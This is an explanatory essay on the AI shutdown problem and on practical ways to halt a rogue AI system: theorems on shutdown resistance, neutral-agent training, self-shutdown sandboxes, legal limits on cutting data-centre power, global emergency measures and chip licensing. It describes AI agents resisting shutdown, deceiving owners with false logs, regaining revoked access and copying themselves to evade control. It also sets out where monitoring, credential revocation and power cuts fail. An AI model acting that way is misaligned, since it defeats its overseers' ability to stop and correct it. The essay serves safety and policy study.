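Building on a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, the philosopher Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement excludes trivial solutions such as a system that never does anything, which would be easy to shut down but which no developer would build.

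Thornley proved three theorems about why the requirements conflict. The first is that any agent that meets six conditions will try to keep the button unpressed if it prefers it unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers it pressed. Most of the conditions are basic requirements of consistency, such as thinking at least one step ahead. The most contestable is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

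An agent with no preference about the button would solve the shutdown problem, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents usually have one. Suppose an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short or a long run before shutdown. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must then prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. The agent can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to care when it shuts down.

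The third theorem concerns patience. An agent that prefers discovering 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today is only moderately patient. If its owners planned to shut it down tonight, it would give up today's 50 facts and spend the day preventing the shutdown, as long as it could then discover 101 facts tomorrow. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to interfere with the shutdown button.

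Thornley thinks that training an agent not to tamper with its shutdown button could help but would give no real assurance, because developers cannot tell how general or how strong the resulting aversion is. The agent might learn not to block a person's way to the button without learning that misleading the person about whether to press it is also tampering. An aversion that held throughout training could also fail when the agent met an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

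### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

Even if many systems would have some reason to avoid shutdown, it does not follow that they would cause a disaster. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines this step with regard to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who consider such a catastrophe a serious possibility have to explain why nobody would switch the dangerous system off. Thorstad argues that they need to show how hard it is to build a competent system that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe, and that the existing arguments do not show this.

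One gap in the coffee argument is in its last premise. A system may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying on may help some of them and harm others. A catastrophe would also ruin most ordinary goals. For example, a system that manages deliveries would have no customers if it helped cause human extinction. Thorstad therefore asks for evidence about what advanced systems will value, and how much.

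Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many simple environments, agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves them no further options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that this theorem would support a prediction of catastrophe only if agents believed they had to completely disempower humanity to prevent shutdown. Hiding one copy of a program, for example, would require much less.

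Thorstad objects to the use of Thornley's first theorem because it leaves out the moment when people ask the agent to stop. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but may still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent can learn from an urgent shutdown request that carrying on may have terrible consequences, and if it cares about people's wishes, it has a further reason to comply. Thorstad adds that even a dog that sometimes disobeys is not going to eat its owner, which suggests that an agent that sometimes disobeys is not necessarily a danger to people.

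Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations that a system never met in training. They assume that the system is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the right behaviour during training. Many of those goals favour staying on in a new situation, so under this assumption the system is likely to resist being switched off. Thorstad calls the assumption implausible, because current models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

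This last criticism of the theorem is convincing, but it does not resolve Thornley's worry about training. A model may generalise well from one snake to another and still fail to recognise that a misleading argument and a blocked door are both ways of preventing a shutdown.

The reply about requests works only if the system cares what people want and thinks they may be right. In the off-switch game, a robot that is 99% sure of its plan overrides a person it expects to be wrong 2% of the time. A request may make matters worse if the system does not care what people want. An agent that values only paperclips, a standard philosophical example of a misguided goal, would treat an urgent request only as a warning that somebody is about to press the button.

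Thorstad accepts that such an agent might resist, but wants an argument that it would be indifferent to people, not an assumption. Thornley offers part of that argument. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or a system may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can yet reliably check which goals it has learned. These are good reasons to think that a system could end up with bad goals, but they do not show how likely that is, or that the goals would be bad enough for the system to ignore a warning of catastrophe.

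Thorstad is therefore right that the theorems alone do not make an existential catastrophe likely. But a developer deciding whether to release a powerful agent needs evidence that it will stop when asked, and a gap in the argument that it will resist is not such evidence. Thorstad also sets a very high threshold for harm. An agent that resisted shutdown for a day could ruin a company or disable a hospital without endangering humanity.

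### What a neutral agent would cost

Thornley's own solution drops the second theorem's assumption that any lack of preference is an exact tie, which the slightest improvement to one option would break. People's preferences don't always work like that. Someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint may have no preference between pistachio and either one.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to try to do well in a run of any given length but to have no preference between any two runs of different lengths, however much they could achieve in either. Such an agent would therefore never give anything up to change when it shuts down. This should hold even if its training had gone wrong and its only goal was to make paperclips. Thornley calls the method a third line of defence, for use if developers fail both to align an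 agent with what people want and to give it a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train agents that can be shut down. The agent collects coins in a small grid until it shuts down, and it can press a button to delay the shutdown. It plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and receives less reward when it chooses a run length it has already chosen often. Its best strategy is to pick a run length at random and then collect the most valuable coins it can in that time.

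Agents trained this way scored 11% or 18% higher for usefulness on new grids than conventionally trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers suspect that the randomness stopped the agents from fitting their behaviour too closely to the training grids. A language model trained with a similar method achieved the maximum usefulness score and chose between run lengths almost evenly.

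Thorstad objects to how the researchers measured usefulness. They compared the value of the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so an agent isn't penalized for choosing a short run. In one of their examples, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 if it doesn't press a button, or a coin worth 4 if it does. A neutral agent presses half the time and averages 3, while an agent that always presses gets 4, yet both receive a perfect score. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and still receive a perfect score.

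Thorstad calls this lost performance a "safety tax" and points out that the number of lost coins has no upper limit. The share of available coins an agent can lose is at most half if it chooses evenly between two run lengths, but up to nine tenths if it chooses evenly among ten. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They rejected that measure because an agent can do well on it only by preferring longer runs, and such an agent might resist shutdown.

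Outside a grid, however, the agent may not have to choose at random. An agent at work can rarely fix exactly how long it will run, because most of its choices leave many lengths possible. Thornley argues that a neutral agent in this position would act as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment, and would carry on with its task. A LessWrong post summarizing the research, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports that in unfamiliar tests the trained agents were significantly less likely to accept a loss to influence when they shut down.

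The coin example therefore proves that neutrality can have serious drawbacks, but not that it would have them in ordinary use. Some drawbacks would probably remain. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral delivery robot has no reason of its own to spend ten minutes recharging, so its designers would have to make recharging part of the job. Experiments on realistic work could measure such drawbacks, and Cullen and colleagues call experiments in larger and more realistic environments a priority.

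### Systems designed to shut themselves down

In March 2026, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a different design in which shutdown is the system's main goal, so that a system powerful enough to be dangerous would use its power to switch itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high. He deliberately breaks Thornley's rule that an agent should not try to cause its own shutdown.

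Researchers noticed the idea's drawback when they studied an earlier version, in which the agent is fairly safe but does no useful work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes this theoretical agent from 2016, which receives negative rewards until it shuts down and so shuts down as soon as it can.

Conitzer's answer is to make it too difficult for a system of ordinary ability to shut itself down. The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, computing environments that limit what a program can reach. The outer one would be as strong as possible. The inner one would be weak enough for a worryingly capable system to escape, with a simple off button just outside it. A less capable system would fail to escape, give up after a short while and turn to its second goal, helping its users.

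The designers would have to make sure every dangerous ability gave the system an easy way to reach the button. If they were worried about unrestricted internet access, for example, they could set up a public website that shut the system down the first time it visited, and tell the system about it. In the July 2026 incident, agents reached the internet without permission weeks before anybody stopped them. A system might try to avoid setting off an ordinary alarm, whereas Conitzer's system would try to set it off. To catch systems that could manipulate people, the designers could add puzzles about other people's beliefs that are easier than manipulating a real person.

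Conitzer has many doubts about the proposal. A system that wanted above all to be off might destroy far more than itself to make sure it was, or first create other AI systems to check that it stayed off. It might delay its shutdown while it rearranged the world to make a successful shutdown more certain. Designers could tell it to shut down quickly and without side effects, but they may not be able to specify this precisely or train the system to do it. The system might also waste its working time trying to escape.

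Conitzer sketches a proof that the method would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous system, but the proof requires four strong assumptions. Every dangerous level of ability must be above some level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build a dangerous one, which rules out large sudden jumps in ability. The system they test must press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger systems.

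The first assumption requires designers to foresee every dangerous ability. The third requires them to have given the system exactly the goal they intended, which is much the same difficulty that other attempts to train a system to accept shutdown face. Conitzer suggests using the method alongside those attempts as an extra safeguard, since it may catch some dangerous systems even if it misses others. But the safeguard could still cause harm if people came to depend on a system that one day reached the button.

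The fourth assumption concerns how developers would respond to a shutdown. Conitzer fears that, instead of studying what had happened and deciding not to continue, they might strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the system back on. They might repeat this after each escape, until the system could do serious damage before it reached the button. Commercial pressure would make this more likely, since a shutdown would take away a company's product overnight. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days when its customers complained.

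## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

If an AI system does not stop when asked and its developer cannot or will not stop it, officials might try to cut off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do this quickly. If private firms refuse to act, the researchers consider the courts the realistic route and the electricity grid "at best a weak backstop".

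The white paper is about loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. When a person misuses a system or an ordinary fault occurs, officials can order the system's owner to act. The paper covers only American authority over the buildings where advanced models run. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so these buildings are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those used for training.

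### A ladder of six responses

Colgan and colleagues put the possible responses in order, with cutting the grid supply last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system and detect trouble | Developer, company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
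| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers and exchanges, owner of the building | Many companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
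| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face shows how the first two steps can fail. OpenAI's staff misjudged early alerts, and its agents regained internet access after staff revoked their credentials. The third step worked because the models had never left OpenAI's own computers, where staff could end the runs.

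Officials would need the sixth step only if the earlier ones had failed. The developer might be unable to act, or unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons. The system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. People might take too long to agree that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures could easily occur together, because a capable system could cause them all by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

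### The middle case

In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles. A power cut would be unlikely to work against a system that could move to new computers faster than people could detect it and issue an order. Colgan and colleagues therefore think a lawful power cut matters most in a middle case, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify and its developer cannot shut it down.

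In one example, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading company's model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent on rented equipment in a colocation data centre, a building that many companies share. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but the model's developer cannot control the agent or the computers it runs on.

Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders can respond. Meanwhile, it gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

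The example requires an agent that can deceive its owner for weeks and enter hundreds of networks but cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. This combination is plausible because the agent would need a copy of its weights and enough specialised processors to run them, and access to a hospital's network provides neither. But an agent with a working billing account might eventually rent suitable processors, so the period in which a power cut would help could be short.

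### Finding the right building

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail today, including difficulty locating the agent's hardware, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Investigators might trace a system through its IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic case in which the trace leads to a few data centres that are easy to find and switch off. In the pessimistic case, many copies run on home computers or machines the system has hijacked. It is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread so widely.

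New grid rules might help with the largest sites. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has drafted rules for registering the owners and operators of computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts (MW) from high-voltage lines. Officials could use the register to find out whom to call about a large data centre, but not which customer's model was running there. A smaller site like the one in the white paper's example might not be listed.

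### Who may order the power off

In the United States, a federal commission regulates electricity transmission and wholesale sales between states, while the states control retail sales, local distribution and utilities' obligations to their customers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Compute Law Blog notes that Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has long required utilities to serve anyone along their lines who asks, at reasonable rates and on uniform terms. A utility would therefore want clear legal authority before disconnecting a paying customer because of what the customer's computers were doing.

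Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) attributes the difficulty of cutting the power mainly to laws that were not written for such an emergency. Legislators had no reason to expect that activity inside one industrial building could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

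Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the federal Energy Department order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission lines during a war or an emergency, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. The department has interpreted this power broadly, using it to keep Michigan's Campbell power plant available although state and federal regulators had already decided that the grid did not need it.

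In May 2026 the energy secretary applied the section to data centres. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) describes an order that let PJM, the largest US grid operator, direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort when rolling blackouts were close. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an October order also allowed a distributor to move large customers to backup power.

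Under these orders, a data centre that switches to its own generators leaves more electricity for households, but its computers keep running. To stop an AI system, the government would have to interpret the section even more broadly, so that a power to connect equipment also covered disconnecting a customer, and then prevent the customer from using its generators. A court might not accept either step.

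Other powers to cut a data centre's supply are also meant for shortages. When PJM proposed its own emergency procedure, it said it had no authority to curtail power to these sites, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. Texas requires customers that use more than 75 MW to reduce their demand in a grid emergency, as Compute Law Blog explains. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities reserve a binding right to shut off a data centre's power during emergencies such as heatwaves. An official could not easily use such a power against a dangerous agent on a mild day with plenty of electricity.

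### What happened when data centres left the grid

Data centres prepare for power failures with batteries and generators. The batteries take over instantly and power the computers until the generators start, and the generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning wheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia. Repeated automatic attempts to restore the line caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, data centres using about 1,500 MW switched to backup power. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate connections, each of which had been drawing 2 to 85 MW. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, put the number of data centres at about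 70.

The data centres' own equipment, not the utility, disconnected them in response to the voltage drops. Some of it was set to disconnect after three drops within a minute and stay off the grid until staff reconnected it by hand. Most of the demand, about 1,260 MW, disappeared at the third drop and did not return for hours.

On 17 February 2025, about 40 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power after a line malfunctioned. PJM puts the lost demand at about 1,500 MW and NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

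The largest switch to backup power came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from a transmission line. Data centres using about 3,800 MW left the grid, and their owners reconnected them within thirty minutes.

Generators can also run for much longer. Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environment agency, that a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days. In all these cases, operators were trying to keep their sites online and nobody was trying to stop them. A government that cut the grid supply could also block fuel deliveries if it had the legal authority and the means.

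### The danger to the grid

Power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. When a lot of demand disappears, they briefly produce too much, and the frequency of the current rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. PJM warns that these swings can damage equipment or cause further disturbances.

In July 2026, data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which helped cause another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect about a minute later. PJM's total demand fell by nearly 4%, and the frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, while the rules allow thirty. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

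Grid planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a power station, rather than the sudden loss of a large amount of demand. NERC compares losing 1,500 MW or more of demand to a large nuclear plant starting up without warning. Reconnecting all the demand at once could also cause problems, so operators need to restore it gradually.

These events are a strong argument against abruptly disconnecting a whole region's data centres to stop one AI system. They are a weaker argument against disconnecting the single building in the middle case. The largest individual loss in July 2024 was 85 MW, about 2% of the load that left the grid two years later. Officials planning a cut could also warn the grid operator, which could reduce generation as the building went offline.

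### How long a system could keep running

Backup fuel and legal delays both lengthen the time it takes to shut down a data centre by cutting its electricity. In an invented example, a data centre needs 10 MW, its generators burn 2,700 litres of diesel an hour, and its tanks hold 129,600 litres, enough for 48 hours. If a court takes 72 hours to issue an order and the utility takes another four to disconnect the site, the data centre could keep running for 72 + 4 + 48 = 124 hours, whereas its operator could shut it down in one hour.

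| How officials try to stop the system | Court | Carrying out the stop | Backup fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ask a willing operator | 0 hours | 1 hour | 0 hours | 1 hour |
| They get a court order against the operator | 72 hours | 1 hour | 0 hours | 73 hours |
| They get a court order against the utility | 72 hours | 4 hours | 48 hours | 124 hours |
| As above, but the site refills its tanks once | 72 hours | 4 hours | 96 hours | 172 hours |

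If the utility is ordered to cut the power, the system keeps running on backup generators for more than five days, or just over seven if one full load of fuel arrives. The fuel would last longer if other tenants moved their work elsewhere, because the building would need less power.

A faster ruling would help, but backup power would still delay the shutdown. If a judge ruled within six hours, an order against the utility would still take 58 hours to stop the system, while an order that the operator obeyed would take seven. Officials would therefore do better to seek an order requiring the operator to turn off the computers and the generators, and to cut grid power only if the operator disobeys.

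All these times start when officials decide to act. By then, the agent in the white paper's example has been breaking into organisations for several weeks, so even the one-hour shutdown would come too late to prevent much of the harm. A shutdown also would not return the victims' money or cancel the credentials the agent had created.

### When the operator cooperates

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, makes a good case that switching off a system locally is technically trivial. A cooperative operator controls both the grid connection and the generators, so backup power is no obstacle. The operator can also switch off one tenant's machines and leave the rest of the building running, which a utility usually cannot do from outside. Colgan and colleagues consider what happens when private firms do not act voluntarily, so their conclusion is compatible with Vermeer's.

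The June 2026 order suggests that officials may not need settled legal authority to get quick compliance. Anthropic took two models offline less than five hours after receiving the order, whose legal basis experts disputed. A data-centre operator might comply as quickly if the Energy Department asked it to shut down.

But Anthropic was withdrawing its own models, whereas the operator in the white paper's example would have to switch off a paying tenant whose own records showed nothing wrong, and might expect a lawsuit if the officials were mistaken. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue and have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs.

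Vermeer's argument also works only if defenders know where the system is running. Axios points out that very capable systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". If those computers are at several sites, officials would need every operator to cooperate, preferably at the same time. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies in place beforehand "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

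Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Perez found that the technical means of stopping an AI agent was usually missing. He suggests that the law could require a private company to maintain a way to stop a system, which a regulator could then order it to use. For a data centre, that might mean a tested procedure for cutting all power to one tenant's machines, including the backup supply.

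An easy shutdown procedure would also be easy to abuse. A criminal, or an AI agent, might impersonate an official and order a hospital's computers off. Perez therefore wants operators to verify who issued a command and whether that person has the authority to give it. The equipment that checks and carries out commands would have to work independently of the agent, which could otherwise block a genuine order if it had broken into the data centre's control system.

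## Emergency measures and planned halts on a world scale

A power cut can stop an AI system only if officials know which buildings it is running in. Vermeer, a RAND scientist, considers it trivial to unplug a local system but is far more pessimistic about one that has escaped human control and spread around the world. Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* and found none that a government could rely on.

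Governments could instead prepare for a halt in advance by making sure they can find, inspect and switch off advanced AI chips. This would do far less damage, but it would take years to set up and rival governments would have to agree to it.

### Three measures against a system that has spread

Vermeer assumes an extreme case in which the system can survive without human maintainers, can act in the physical world as well as online, and is an imminent threat to the US government and to people everywhere. He considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, which rules out cutting the power to particular data centres.

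The most destructive measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear warheads exploding in space would send out bursts of energy that can damage electronics and power lines on the ground. Vermeer thinks this would make sense only if four things were true:

- The pulse would have to disable enough of the equipment the system needs. Ordinary building materials weaken it, and large computing facilities may have particularly good shielding.
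- The United States would need enough warheads, probably hundreds for a worldwide effect.
- The attack would have to hurt the AI system more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it.
- Other nuclear powers would have to hold back from retaliating, although the attack would look exactly like a first strike.

Nobody can check the first condition without setting off a weapon. The third could fail badly if the system had backups or shielded machines, because the system might recover while people were still without electricity, communications and computers. Vermeer expects that a less destructive measure, such as cutting power to a region, would be better where officials can identify specific targets.

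The second measure, a global internet shutdown, would be meant to stop the system from copying itself further and coordinating its existing copies. Banks, emergency services, factories and armed forces also depend on the internet, so a long shutdown would itself do enormous harm.

A government could try to disrupt the way networks direct traffic to one another, but it would need control of most of the companies that run the internet's backbone, many of which are outside the United States. Disrupting the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses might be easier, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are headquartered in the United States. But a capable AI system could bypass the directory by using the numerical addresses directly.

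Disconnecting the equipment itself would be more thorough. The closest things the internet has to physical chokepoints are exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and undersea cables, which carry more than 99% of traffic between continents. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchange points, and in early 2025 more than 600 cables were in service or planned. A small share of these sites handles much of the traffic, so a partial disconnection could slow an AI system's spread. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in any useful time. Even if thousands of people at hundreds of sites cooperated, satellites and private connections would still carry traffic.

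The third measure is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. A hunter/killer system would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. The restrictions needed to keep it under human control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue system. But it could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

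Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls them highly speculative. He treats an off switch for digital vermin as optional, because the rogue system might find it and use it. Without one, people would have released a second self-copying program that they could not recall, just as they cannot recall published model weights.

### Containing a system and getting rid of it

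Even a successful internet shutdown would leave copies of the system running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it, and warns that ending containment too early would bring back the original emergency. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on ordinary devices and start again when the networks came back.

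Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, also distinguishes situations where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Preparation can move a situation from the second group to the first. For example, engineers could give power stations physical shutdown controls that only people can operate.

Stocks of food and medicine would make an emergency shutdown less deadly, so leaders might be more willing to order one, though the stocks would not help anyone find the hidden copies. Gruetzemacher thinks such preparations are politically easier than slowing AI development. They would also be useful in a war or a severe storm, which makes them easier to justify if no AI emergency ever comes.

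Some losses of control might not involve a hostile system. Many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to supervise could drain a financial market or overload a power grid. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for these accidents, like those that pause trading on stock exchanges. The breakers can be simple because the systems are not trying to evade them, and operators could install them now.

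### A simulated attack

RAND has tested how officials might respond to a rogue system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times, starting in spring 2025, with eleven to fourteen participants each time. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

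In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

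In every run, participants first wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and tried to deter China elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI system, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that had mobilised against China in the first week would be unlikely to get that help a week later.

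Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They found it harder to decide what to switch off. In all four runs they wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything, but they thought the government had little ability to do this. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the companies that made and ran them could act in time. Some suggested physical off switches and manual backups. In two runs they also discussed whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, but could not agree. Some feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

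Once participants knew that AI agents were responsible, they considered counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wished they already had detailed plans, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI.

The exercise is useful evidence of what officials would lack in such a crisis, but not of how likely the crisis is. The designers chose a system that had already spread everywhere, and many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The designers also told participants who was responsible after a week. By comparison, in July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, two American companies willing to talk to each other, took nine days to connect the intrusion with OpenAI's agents.

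### What governments would have to build first

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Peter Barnett and two colleagues list what a coordinated halt would require. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a halt. Governments might need to restrict three activities: training new models, running existing ones, and post-training, which adapts a finished model or adds to its abilities. If nobody has built a dangerous model yet, limits on training may be enough. Once one exists, governments also have to control who runs it.

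The plans rely mainly on controlling chips. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised processors, and a few dozen advanced factories make them. Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures and grade how ready the technology is for each. They find no technical obstacle to 15 of them, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, and monitoring data centres continuously with inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras. Another 12 need significant work. The remaining eight, including chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use, lack working prototypes.

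The measures a government needs depend on its plan. Barnett and colleagues compare five plans. Two are their own, a last-minute halt and a moratorium on making chips. Others had already published the remaining three, *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and *Superintelligence Strategy*.

| Plan | How it would work | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | Governments act after serious harm, first with an emergency shutdown and then with worldwide limits on computing | Control of existing chips, limits on releasing models, bans on some research |
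| Chip Production Moratorium | Countries stop making new AI chips | Surveillance of chip factories |
| *A Narrow Path* | National laws and a treaty prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for twenty years | Licences based on computing power, bans on dangerous abilities, proof of safety |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Countries prevent autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people | Computing limits enforced by the chips themselves, stricter legal liability |
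| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States threaten to sabotage one another's most destabilising AI projects | Export controls, protection of weights and research secrets |

The moratorium is the simplest to check, because advanced chip factories are large and rivals can use satellite images and electricity consumption to see whether one has shut down. Its effect depends heavily on when it starts. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the computing power available for AI would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. On those figures, a moratorium that began in 2027 would leave ten times as much computing power in use as one that began in 2025, though still a tenth of what would otherwise exist in 2030.

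Chip controls also work less well as researchers find ways to do more with the same hardware, so several of the plans include limits on research. Barnett and colleagues mention banning some kinds of work, monitoring researchers' computers, and tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for. In some circumstances governments might have to restrict sales of powerful home computers. These would be severe intrusions, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand governments' power over AI. They argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require even more invasive measures, and might not work at all.

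Governments would have to prepare most of these measures before a crisis. Inspectors need a record of where the chips went, which becomes harder to compile each year that sales go unrecorded. Engineers have to design any controls into a chip before a factory makes it. Some preparations would also help against an AI system that had already escaped. Cloud companies, online payment services and freelance-work sites could check more strictly that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for the system to rent processors or hire helpers.

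### Chips that need permission to run

Nitzberg, the Berkeley researcher, has proposed chips that need regular permission to run. Axios describes a similar 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would need a valid operating licence.

The licensing authority might send such a chip a licence containing the chip's identity and an expiry date, with a digital signature that only the authority can produce. The chip would check the signature and run until the licence expired. To stop the chip, the authority would decline to renew the licence. It would not need to enter the building or persuade the owner, and the site's backup generators would not keep the chip running.

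The authority would have to decide how long each licence lasts. In the invented example below, each chip renews its licence only on expiry, and the expiry times are spread evenly.

| Length of licence | Longest time a chip keeps running after renewals end | Chips that stop if the licensing service fails for six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | All of them |
| 1 day | 1 day | 25% |
| 30 days | 30 days | About 0.8% |

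A one-minute licence would stop a dangerous system almost immediately, but a fault at the licensing service would also stop every licensed chip worldwide, including any that hospitals relied on. A thirty-day licence would prevent most accidental shutdowns but could give an escaped system another month. The licences would also complicate Vermeer's internet shutdown, because chips that renewed their licences online would soon stop, including those that defenders were using.

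The authority could not tell from licensing which chips a rogue system was using. Licensing also would not affect older chips without the feature, which could still run models whose weights were already circulating.

Versions of the technology exist, but the Center for a New American Security accepts that engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues put such controls in their least-ready group.

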